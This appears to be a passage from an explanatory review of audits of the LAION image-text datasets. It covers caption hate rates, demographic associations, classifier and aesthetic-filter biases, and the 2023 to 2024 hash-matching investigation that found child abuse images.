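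### Hateful captions in a small and a large list

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether LAION's captions became more hateful as its datasets grew. They scored 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en with pysentimiento, a free software package for analysing text. It separately estimates how likely each caption is to be hateful, to target someone in particular and to be aggressive.

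The team defined the hate content rate as the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold:

hate content rate = 100 × (captions scoring above the threshold) / (all captions in the sample)

The share of captions scoring above a threshold of 0.5 was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The paper gives these same two figures for captions that exceed the threshold on any of the three scores and for captions that exceed it on the hateful score alone, so it is unclear which they are. LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, also had the higher rate at all the other thresholds.

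The team reports that the share of flagged captions is about 12% higher in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M. This figure is deliberately cautious because it compares the upper end of the margin of error for LAION-400M (0.304%) with the lower end for LAION-2B-en (0.341%). The best estimates, 0.298% and 0.344%, differ by 15%. Applied to the full datasets, they imply about 1.2 million flagged captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en. Most of that increase in number comes from LAION-2B-en having more captions.

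The higher rate in LAION-2B-en is unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference was consistent across files. The team calculated a rate for each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en. The rates ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% in LAION-2B-en.

It is less certain that the classifier measures hate. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, and 0.93 to the title of a pornographic video about a shoplifter. A T-shirt with the slogan "shut up and be a don like nancy" scored 0.56 for targeting someone. The rate therefore includes text about politics, pornography and novelty clothing. Because the rate is so low, even rare mistakes can make up much of it. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 harmless captions, false alarms account for about two thirds of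 the rate for LAION-400M. The classifier may also miss a lot of hateful text, because its training data concerned hatred of women and immigrants in particular. The team recommends repeating the comparison with other classifiers.

Judging captions without their pictures causes further errors. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the captions' hate scores with p_unsafe, which LAION computed from the images alone. The classifier flagged 6.25% of captions as hateful where p_unsafe was at least 0.5, and 0.24% where it was lower. But so many more pictures scored below 0.5 that they probably account for over half of the hateful captions. The team found captions about sexual violence against women next to inoffensive pictures. A program that reads only text also cannot detect a degrading picture with a harmless caption.

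Size may not be the only reason the data got worse, although the word "scaling" in the first paper's title suggests that it was the cause. LAION also lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two lists, and the team suspects that LAION drew on poorer parts of the web for the second. Comparing only two lists cannot separate these causes or establish a general law.

### Who appears with crime words

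The hate content rate does not depend on who is in the picture. Girrbach and colleagues brought the two together by combining captions with their gender and race labels for the people in LAION-400M. They chose 63 words related to crime, ranging from "thief", "gangster" and "terrorist" to "arrest", "warrant" and "phishing", and collected every picture with one of these words in its alt-text. After setting aside pictures with unclear or mixed labels, they compared each group's share with its usual share:

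Δ = (share of pictures with crime words) / (share of all pictures) − 1

Suppose people labelled Middle Eastern appear in 3% of all labelled pictures and in 9.18% of those with crime words. Then Δ = 9.18 / 3 − 1 = 2.06, or +206%. The two shares are invented, but the team did measure a Δ of +206%.

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
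| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A change of +206% roughly triples a group's share, but a small share can still be small after tripling. White people make up at least 56% of the person boxes with a racial label. If their share of pictures is the same, a 22% fall leaves them at about 44% of the pictures with crime words, still the largest group.

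Group size also limits how high Δ can go, because no share can exceed 100%. Men are about 55% of the people labelled male or female, so their highest possible Δ is 1 / 0.55 − 1, or +82%. For a group that starts at 3%, the maximum is above +3,200%. An increase of 57% would take men to 86% and reduce women from 45% to 14%. Men are therefore much closer to their limit than Middle Eastern people are, though the table seems to show the opposite.

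The figures measure who appears in pictures whose captions contain crime words, not whom the captions call criminals. Someone photographed next to the word "arrest" may be the suspect, but could also be a police officer, a lawyer or a minister giving a press conference. The list includes many court terms, such as "indictment", "acquittal" and "parole", and some words that also have innocent meanings. "Battery" is a crime in American law but also a phone part, and an "assassin" may be a video game character. Splitting the list into accusations such as "thug" and procedural words such as "warrant" would show how much these ambiguities affect the figures.

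### Positive and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues also measured the tone of the captions with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and combines their values into a score from −1 to 1. They excluded captions that scored exactly zero. Among the remaining captions, 21% of those for women and 33% of those for men were negative. The share was highest for people labelled Middle Eastern, at 40%.

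Captions had an average VADER sentiment score of 0.12 for women and 0.06 for men. The average was 0.03 for Middle Eastern people, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people. These differences are small on a scale from −1 to 1. The team also found more positive captions for women when it used trained sentiment classifiers, so that result does not depend on VADER's word list alone.

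The sentiment result overlaps with the crime result because "murderer" and "terrorist" are negative words, so a group that often appears with them will tend to have more negative captions. A positive caption may also be disrespectful. "Beautiful" and "sexy" raise the scores of captions about women on this kind of scale, and some of the pornographic captions that the 2021 audit found would probably score well.

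### Topics associated with each group

To study what the pictures show, the team used descriptions from a vision-language model instead of the alt-text. The model had generated a paragraph about each of the roughly 200 million detected people, with instructions to keep to objective details. The team turned these descriptions into vectors and trained sparse autoencoders on them. These neural networks break each vector down into a few recurring patterns. The team matched every pattern with the closest entries in a list of 2,392 topics, such as "ice hockey" or "poverty", and calculated how strongly each topic is associated with each of 14 groups, one for every combination of gender and race.

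The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

Here P(i) is the probability that a description concerns group i, P(t) the probability that it concerns topic t, and P(i, t) the probability that it concerns both. Suppose a group appears in 5% of descriptions and a topic in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of descriptions. If they appear together in 0.4%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4 ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative value means that the two appear together less often than they would by chance.

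PMI expresses the comparison used for crime words on a logarithmic scale: PMI = log(1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative increase. An increase of 206% gives a PMI of log 3.06 = 1.12.

The table gives a selection of the topics with the highest PMI for each group.

| Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
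| East Asian | anime, video games, martial arts | anime, Chinese culture, pets and dolls |
| Latino | bull riding, luxury cars, soccer | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
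| White | men's health, ice hockey, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Many of these topics are unsurprising because the groups are partly defined by region. The team also trained the race classifier on pictures found by searching captions for country names, which may strengthen links such as the one between South Asian men and cricket. Other topics give a narrow picture of a region. Girrbach and colleagues point out that the weapons and military topics make the Middle East look like a place of armed conflict, and that the market and food topics make Southeast Asia look underdeveloped.

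Some results are artifacts of the method. "Java (programming language)" ranked high for Southeast Asian people because Java is also an Indonesian island. "Curling" ranks near the top for Black women, probably because of curly hair. The team could not explain why "volcanic eruption" also ranks near the top for them. A model generated the descriptions, and its own associations may have introduced some of the stereotypes.

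The topics associated with White people are more general, including health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers. The team takes this as confirmation that the dataset treats White people as the default. But the pattern is partly a result of how PMI is calculated. A group's PMI with any topic cannot exceed −log P(i), where P(i) is the group's share of all descriptions, so larger groups have lower maximums. A group that accounts for a quarter of descriptions can reach 1.39 at most, while one that accounts for 1% can reach 4.6. White people would therefore have weaker and less distinctive associations than smaller groups even if the web treated everyone alike.

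### Angry men and smiling women

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the classifier Emo-AffectNet to label the expressions in their sample of 79,902 faces from the cleaned LAION-5B. Most faces were labeled happy or neutral, and few were labeled as showing fear, disgust or surprise. Happy faces were slightly more common in the English part of the dataset, while neutral and sad faces were more common in the multilingual part.

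The team measured the link between expression and gender with Ducher's Z, which they had also used for age and gender. Z expresses the gap between observed and expected overlap as a fraction of the largest gap possible. If one label is rarer than the other, as anger is rarer than being male, the formula for a positive association simplifies to

Z = (share of men among angry faces − share of men among all faces) / (1 − share of men among all faces).

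For pairs that occur together less often than expected, the numerator stays as it was in the original formula and the denominator becomes the largest possible shortfall:

Z = (p_both − p_a × p_b) / (p_a × p_b − max(0, p_a + p_b − 1)).

The max term is there because two very common labels must overlap. If 70% of faces were male and 60% were happy, at least 30% would have to be both.

Z was 0.42 for men and anger. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of the faces male. Using the midpoint of 59%, the share of men among angry faces is 0.59 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.59) = 0.76, or about three quarters. Men were also more common than expected among disgusted faces. The association between women and happiness is weaker, with a Z of 0.19, which implies that women are around half of the happy faces, compared with 41% of all faces.

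Age had a weaker effect. People under 30 were less common than expected among angry and disgusted faces, and older people among frightened, sad and surprised ones. Since the women in the dataset are younger on average than the men, age may explain a little of the gender difference in anger.

The racial differences are small and depend partly on which program assigned the race labels. With both programs, Indian faces were less common than expected among frightened and surprised faces, and Latino faces among angry and sad ones. Middle Eastern faces were less common among surprised ones. (The paper's summary of these results links Indian people with fear and surprise, which could give the impression that they show these expressions more often.)

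The 95% confidence interval for the association between men and anger runs from 0.40 to 0.43, but this covers only sampling error. Emo-AffectNet, the expression classifier, labels 66.4% of faces correctly on a standard test. Random mistakes would make the association look weaker than it is, but mistakes that depend on gender could create a false one. The result fits a stereotype that psychologists call "angry man, happy woman". If the people who labelled the classifier's training pictures shared this stereotype, they may have read the same frown as anger on a man and as something else on a woman. The team used two programs to label gender but only one to label expressions, so agreement between the gender programs does not rule out this bias. The team could test for it with a few hundred faces labelled by people who could not tell the person's gender, though such labels are hard to get.

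### News, commerce or prejudice

The evidence suggests that these pairings have different origins for different groups. News coverage probably explains much of the association between Middle Eastern people and crime words. LAION-400M comes from web pages collected between 2014 and 2021, a period that included war in Syria and attacks by the Islamic State, and Middle Eastern men also appear with weapons and the military. The sexual captions seem to have more commercial causes. Pornographic sites sort their videos by ethnicity and orientation, and websites have a reason to fill alt-text with popular search terms. Advertising would also explain many of the images of smiling women.

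Neither explanation rules out prejudice. Editors choose which crimes to report and which photograph to print, and even an accurate report can pass on an injustice. Birhane and colleagues cite US research that found innocent Black people are seven and a half times as likely as White people to be convicted of murder. A caption that correctly names a convicted Black man adds to the association between Black men and crime, whether or not he committed the crime. The business practice of sorting women by ethnicity for sexual entertainment depends on stereotypes.

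LAION's list includes the web address of every picture, so researchers could test some of this. If the +206% figure fell to near zero when news sites were excluded, coverage of conflict and terrorism would be the main cause. If it stayed high among shops, blogs and forums, that explanation would be doubtful.

Where the pictures come from matters to anyone who wants to fix the data, because a filter for explicit images does not remove crime reports. Training an image generator favours any link between captions and faces that helps the network predict the noise added to images, whether the pictures come from a newspaper or a hate site.

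Image generators can learn some associations from the pictures alone, without captions. Few captions mention that someone looks angry, but if most angry faces in the training pictures are male, a network that has begun to form an angry face will predict the noise better by giving it male features.

How much these patterns affect a generator also depends on which part of the data was used to train it. Most of Stable Diffusion 1.5's training used pictures that an automatic score had rated as attractive. If advertisements score higher than news photographs, its training data contained fewer crime captions and more smiling women than these studies of the wider data suggest.

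## Tests of the filters that decided what stayed in

The people and captions counted so far are from pairs that passed LAION's software, which used the CLIP score to decide what entered the list. Two other programs tagged explicit and otherwise offensive pictures. Another rated how appealing each picture was, and Stable Diffusion's developers used those ratings to choose most of their later training data. Researchers can test such programs by running them on pictures they already know something about and counting the mistakes.

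### Whose pictures fail the CLIP cut-off

Finding out whom a filter removes requires the pictures from before and after filtering. LAION did not keep the candidates it rejected, so nobody can run this test directly on LAION-5B. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) instead used DataComp, a later project that also gathered image-text pairs from Common Crawl but published the pairs as they were before CLIP filtering. They scored 12.8 million of these pairs with CLIP and kept the top 30%, as DataComp's developers had done. They then compared the percentage of each group's pairs that survived, called the pass rate.

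For gender, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis service on 100,000 of the pictures and used the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Male-labelled pictures outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, which implies that about 29% of the men's pictures passed and 25% of the women's. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the group with fewer pictures also lost a larger proportion of them. A second labelling method gave a slightly smaller gap, 28% against 25%. Among people under 20, pictures of girls and young women were more numerous than pictures of boys and young men and passed more often. Above that age, the reverse was true.

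Race does not fit this pattern. Pictures grouped as White made up two thirds of the total but had the second-lowest pass rate. Those grouped as Asian had the lowest, and those grouped as Black had the highest. The team assigned these groups by comparing the pictures' CLIP vectors with those of reference portraits. Because the filter also uses CLIP, the race figures are weaker evidence than the gender figures.

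Captions showed larger differences. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other language, and captions from American and British news sites passed more often than those from news sites elsewhere. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people failed much more often than captions with other identity words. This may be because a photograph rarely shows anyone's sexual orientation, which leaves CLIP little to match. That seems likelier than CLIP rejecting the captions as offensive, because it was not built to detect offensive text. By contrast, 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women" passed, even though pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. This could happen if a caption with the word "woman" usually describes the picture, while many other pictures of women carry only a product name.

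The filter also kept captions with "queen" or "girl" more often when they mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" more often when they mentioned men.

These results don't show that CLIP would reject a picture because of who is in it. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt-text. Stock-photo sites, which have a commercial reason to describe their pictures well, had by far the highest pass rate of any kind of website. The reason pictures were rejected doesn't change the make-up of the dataset, but it matters to anyone trying to design a fairer filter.

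The results for English captions probably hold for LAION-5B. LAION-5B and DataComp both started from Common Crawl, and with the version of CLIP that LAION used, the cut-off for the top 30% of DataComp's pool is 0.281, almost the same as LAION's 0.28. But Hong and colleagues tested a larger version of CLIP, and DataComp's developers had already removed material that their own detectors flagged as explicit. LAION also rejected about 90% of its candidates, compared with DataComp's 70%, which suggests the two pools differed. The language result is the least likely to apply to LAION-5B, because LAION scored other languages with a multilingual CLIP and a lower cut-off, while Hong and colleagues used an English-trained model for all languages.

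### How LAION tagged explicit pictures

LAION wanted a detector that anyone could inspect, so its volunteers built one. Schuhmann and colleagues chose keywords for five classes: neutral, drawing, sexy, porn and hentai (explicit anime-style drawings). They collected pictures from LAION-400M whose CLIP vectors were close to those of the keywords, and added artworks from two other collections. The resulting training set had about 682,000 pictures, of which 370,000 were neutral and 208,000 pornographic. They used it to train EfficientNetV2, a standard image-recognition network, and counted sexy, porn and hentai as explicit.

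The test used 1,000 hand-checked pictures from each class. The network flagged 96.45% of the explicit pictures and 7.96% of the harmless ones.

LAION then replaced this network with a simpler one that takes a picture's CLIP vector and returns a single number, p_unsafe. The published error rates are for the earlier model, so they are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the tags in LAION-5B. LAION left the tagged pictures, about 3% of the total, in the dataset so researchers could study them and work on better filters.

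### Why most flags can be wrong

The two error rates look good, but their effect depends on how common explicit pictures are. Suppose 1% of a million pictures are explicit.

| | Explicit | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,645 | 78,804 |
| Not flagged | 355 | 911,196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Only 9,645 of the 88,449 flags are right, or about 11%. In general,

share of flags that are right = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b)),

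where b is the share of pictures that are explicit, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless pictures that it flags. In LAION's test set, three of the five classes were explicit, so b was 0.6 and about 95% of the flags were right. The same detector goes from 95% to 11% only because harmless pictures are so much more common in the second case.

At the scale of LAION-5B, 355 misses per million become about 2.1 million explicit pictures without a tag.

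The final model's false-alarm rate must have been lower than the one in the table, though. At the table's error rates, LAION would have tagged 8.8% of the pictures, but it tagged only 3%. The final model must therefore have flagged at most about 3% of the harmless pictures. If 1% of the pictures on the list are explicit and the final model caught the same share of them as the first model did, about a third of its flags are right.

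*DiffusionDB* (2022) presents a collection of pictures made by users of Stable Diffusion. It reports a test of another five-class detector on 5,000 of these pictures, chosen at random and labelled by hand. The detector caught 97% of the explicit pictures, but only 31.5% of the pictures it flagged were explicit.

The number of misses is harder to estimate because it depends on the true share of explicit pictures and on how well the final model catches them. LAION's test may have been too easy. Pictures close to a keyword such as "porn" are probably clear cases, and a detector trained on them could do worse on unusual ones.

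### Harmless photographs of women

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested the final, CLIP-based model in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They ran it on photographs of people from two research collections, Microsoft's MSCOCO and one that Google gathered from the web. They treated all the photographs as harmless and counted a photograph as flagged if it scored above 0.7.

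| People in the picture | Flagged, Google's collection | Flagged, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5% | 5.1% |
| Men | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Lighter skin | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Darker skin | 1.9% | 1.2% |

In Google's collection, which is more like LAION's, the model flagged women 28 times as often as men. Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. The rate was highest for people aged 15 to 29, at 12.3%, compared with 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64 and 1.2% for children. The model flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people.

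A few of the flags may have been fair, since the team mentions that some flagged pictures had a more sexual tone, but this could hardly explain a gap this large. The team also covered random parts of pictures and found that covering women's faces changed the score most. In one picture, the score depended mostly on a woman's face rather than on the less clothed man beside her. The likely cause is that most of the explicit pictures in the training data showed women, so the model learned to associate women's faces with explicit content.

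These false alarms could account for most of LAION's tags. People appear in nearly 30% of the pictures in LAION-400M. If the model flags 7.5% of harmless pictures of people, as it did in Google's collection, it would wrongly flag about 2% of all pictures, out of the 3% that LAION tagged.

The effect depends on how users apply the tags. If they start with equal numbers of harmless pictures of women and men and remove those with an unsafe-content score above 0.7, pictures of women will make up 45% of the remainder, based on the rates for Google's collection. A lower limit, such as the 0.1 that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, removes more pictures.

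Leu and colleagues did not measure how many explicit pictures the model misses, because they had no reliable labelled collection of such pictures and downloading one would have raised ethical problems.

The model is still available. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* documentation describes it as part of a toolkit for preparing training data. Some newer projects filter more strictly than LAION did. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, used three different detectors and discarded the pictures they flagged instead of tagging them. Using several detectors should reduce the number of unsafe images missed, but it also combines their false alarms. If all of them are more likely to flag pictures of women, using them together will make the imbalance worse.

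### Q16 and other offensive content

Violence, racism and cruelty need a different detector, and LAION used Q16. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) named it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* after a question in the standard datasheet for datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting, threatening or a cause of anxiety. Schramowski also worked on LAION-5B.

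Q16 classifies a picture as acceptable or inappropriate by checking which of two text vectors, one for each class, is closer to the picture's CLIP vector. *UnsafeBench* (2024) explains that the two vectors start as ordinary sentences saying that the image is positive or negative. Training then adjusts the vectors until they separate a set of labelled examples as well as possible.

The examples came from a psychology collection of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated for how moral or immoral their content was. Schramowski and colleagues left out the neutral pictures and used the 962 with low ratings and the 712 with high ratings. The best version of Q16 classified 96.3% of these correctly, compared with 78 to 85% for ordinary image-recognition networks.

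This test has the same weakness as LAION's, because more than half of the pictures were inappropriate. It also contained no neutral pictures, which make up most of the web. Schramowski and colleagues meant Q16 to flag too much, so that a person could look through the results. Q16 flagged about 40,000 of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a research collection. Nobody could check LAION-5B in this way, since even 1% of it is 58 million pictures.

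Schuhmann and colleagues looked at the most frequent words in the captions of flagged English image-text pairs. Many concerned pornography, weapons, murder, slavery and racism, but others concerned Halloween costumes, zombies, films and games. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that Q16 reflects the norms of the people who rated its examples and what CLIP had already learned.

Because LAION used CLIP both to select the pairs and to produce both kinds of safety tag, a picture that CLIP misreads could pass all of these checks. Neither kind of tag takes the caption into account, so *Into the LAION's Den* recommends filtering text and images together.

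### Whose taste the aesthetic score reflects

The aesthetic score influenced Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than the safety tags did, since 72% of the model's training steps used pictures selected by that score. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reconstructs the score's origins from public documents and an unlisted video. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, worked alone to build the predictor that produces the score. This small network uses a picture's CLIP vector to estimate how people would rate the picture from 1 to 10. Schuhmann tried several designs and chose the one whose results looked best to him. He trained it on three image collections.

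| Collection | Pictures | Origin | Raters | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | online photography contests, 2002 to 2012 | users of the contest website | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | image generators | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The contest site was in English, and its users were probably mostly Western. In the second collection, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, and according to its documentation, their taste leans towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Most pictures in the two newer collections have a rating from only one person.

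Contest scores also tended to be lower for unpleasant themes, such as fear, so the predictor may have learned to give grim pictures lower scores. That would support the suspicion that Stable Diffusion's later training data contained fewer crime reports and angry faces than LAION-5B as a whole.

For the audit, the team searched the captions of 1.2 billion English pairs with a score of at least 4.5 and compared them with those scoring at least 6.5. Captions mentioning women, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common in the top group than chance would predict, while those mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were less common. The absolute numbers differ even more: 15,706 captions in the top group contain "woman" or "women", 102 contain "gay", nine contain "transgender" and none contain "non-binary".

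Only about 625,000 pictures, or one in 1,900, score 6.5 or higher. Developers often fine-tune models on them, but Stable Diffusion used lower cut-offs of 4.5 to 5. The preference for women may be much weaker at those cut-offs, but the audit compares captions only at 6.5.

The team also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, nearly all of them Western paintings and photographs or Japanese woodblock prints, and none of them African, Islamic or Egyptian works. The team sees a colonial taste in this, but much of it may come from the difference between flat pictures and objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest, at 4.29. The team also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia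 of art. The predictor favoured realism there, giving at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. The team concludes that the score "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism".

Two later studies changed one feature of a face at a time, which caption counts cannot do. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs in small steps. Both changes lowered the predictor's score, and changing the background by the same amount lowered it about as much. The predictor therefore seems to penalise editing more than any skin tone. But it clearly scored darker skin higher on 54 computer-generated faces, so an audit that used only generated faces would have reached the wrong conclusion about real ones. Xu changed only skin lightness, not hair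 or facial features, so the results do not rule out a racial preference.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 features in 100 celebrity portraits. The features most closely linked to a higher LAION score were blond hair (a correlation of 0.37), a pointy nose (0.35), earrings (0.34) and arched eyebrows (0.32), while a moustache lowered it (−0.31). Earrings, arched eyebrows and the lack of a moustache are all more common in pictures of women, which fits the caption audit, though Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in the results. The effect is modest, and gender itself was not among the five strongest features.

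Attractiveness wasn't among them either, although it was the strongest feature for four of five newer scoring models trained on people's choices between pictures. Two of the newer models also generally rank pictures of White people highest, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). Findings about LAION's predictor are therefore of little use for judging generators that developers tuned with newer scores.

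LAION's filters seem to have opposing effects on the share of pictures that show women. In tests, the CLIP cut-off rejected a larger share of pictures of women than of men, and the explicit-content score (p_unsafe) wrongly flagged a larger share, while the aesthetic score favoured captions that mention women. The tests used different pictures and cut-offs, so their results can't be added up. But p_unsafe is published for every pair and anyone can compute the aesthetic score, so researchers could take a sample of LAION-2B-en, apply the limits used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and count the women before and after each step.

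## Matching the dataset against lists of known child abuse images

LAION's filters estimated what a picture showed. Known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be detected more dependably, because child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images their analysts have already identified. A program can compare files with these lists without anyone looking at the pictures. LAION released LAION-5B without making this comparison. In late 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked part of the dataset against such lists, and LAION checked the whole dataset against them in 2024.

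Thiel reported 3,226 entries as suspected child abuse images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION later removed 2,236, about one in every 2.6 million entries in the dataset. Possessing even one such image is a crime in the United States and many other countries, and a child was abused to make it. Thiel and LAION disagree about how many more the dataset contained.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

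A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from every bit of a file. Identical files always have the same code, and different files almost never do. If a website saves a picture at a new size, the code changes completely, even if the picture looks the same.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. The most widely used system for abuse images is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. As *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains, it filters the image, divides it into parts, takes measurements from each part, and compares the resulting vector with the vectors of known images. Two pictures x and y match if

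d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ t,

where h is the perceptual hash, d a measure of distance, and t a threshold. A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

For a dataset of links, exact matching has the advantage that it still works after the images have gone offline, if someone stored their hashes earlier. Perceptual matching needs the image itself, unless someone calculated its perceptual hash while it was still online.

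Both methods find only images that are already on a list. The details of PhotoDNA and the main American hash list are secret so that offenders cannot use them to avoid detection. *Do You See What I See?* points out that this secrecy also prevents independent audits. Only a few organisations can repeat the counts for LAION-5B.

### What Thiel checked

People had suspected the problem for some time. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove child abuse images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it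 anyway.

Thiel began work in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had found entries that looked suspicious and could not get anyone to act. The first sample produced no matches. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years, so he concentrated on entries that LAION's own software had rated as likely to be explicit, and checked hundreds of thousands of images.

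In outline, the checks worked like this:

1. Stanford's software sent an image's web address to PhotoDNA, which fetched the image and compared it with known material. The researchers neither downloaded nor viewed it.
2. They passed matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at such images. The staff could confirm a match, reject it, or record that they could not tell the person's age.
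3. Other automated methods suggested further candidates, including images that were not on any list. One was a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. The Canadian Centre checked the strongest candidates from Thorn's classifier too.
4. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of abuse images in the United States, provided exact hashes. The researchers compared them with hashes that LAION had published with the dataset.

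The figure of 1,008 is fairly solid because, with the second step, it does not depend on software alone. The other 2,218 suspected entries are harder to interpret. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", so an unconfirmed entry was not necessarily a false alarm. Some may have shown adults, or people whose age nobody could establish from the picture. The abstract of *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the amount cautiously, as "many hundreds" of known instances and many new candidates that outside parties later verified.

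Some of the images came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Thiel explained that platforms usually check a picture when someone uploads it. Pictures uploaded before a platform introduced these checks, or that analysts added to the lists later, can therefore stay online, where a web crawl collects them. He suggested that platforms rescan their old content.

### Why he expected more

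Thiel calls the result a significant undercount and gives four reasons: the hash lists are incomplete, many images had gone offline, LAION had not made the original image files available, and the software that rated images as unsafe makes mistakes. He chose which entries to check largely by that software's ratings, so any abuse image it rated as harmless was likely to be missed.

About 30% of the web addresses checked were dead. If abuse images were as common behind dead links as behind working ones, the full number would be 43% higher than the number found (for the confirmed entries, 1,008 / 0.7 = 1,440). The true number could be higher still, because abuse images should disappear faster than others as websites and hotlines try to take them down.

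Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be 30 to 50% higher because of dead links alone, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found. He didn't say whether he meant the confirmed entries, which would give roughly 2,000 to 5,000, or all suspected entries, which would give 6,500 to 16,000. He wrote in his report that anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B's images, even in late 2023, would possess thousands of illegal ones. This is a reasonable inference from the suspected entries, but outside experts had confirmed only about a thousand.

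### Withdrawal and a complaint about the press

LAION took down its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it said that European data protection law required it to delete such data immediately. It also said that it had developed "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before publication.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell the organisation responsible first, so it can fix a fault before others exploit it. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION, and said the study was not "some kind of gotcha".

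LAION has a point, since it withdrew the data within a day of hearing about the study and could have done so earlier if told privately. But private notice would not have affected the many copies on other people's computers. Stanford had also reported the addresses to the American and Canadian centres, which can ask websites to remove the images, and removing them protects victims more than correcting a list of links does.

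Thiel mainly criticised what LAION had done before release. It had used CLIP to compare images with words describing unwanted content, and he thought some of the words were poorly chosen. He said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while collecting the data if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. That is probably an overstatement, since altered copies can escape exact matching and even perceptual matching makes mistakes. But LAION downloaded the images anyway to calculate their CLIP vectors, and could have had them checked against the lists at that point.

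### Sixteen million hashes and 2,236 links

In 2024 LAION compared the dataset with lists from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Thiel also provided hashes. LAION could do this without opening any links because it already had exact hashes of the images from early 2023. It had calculated them to protect against data poisoning, after *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone could buy expired web domains and replace the pictures that a dataset linked to.

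| Source of the hashes | Different hashes provided | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

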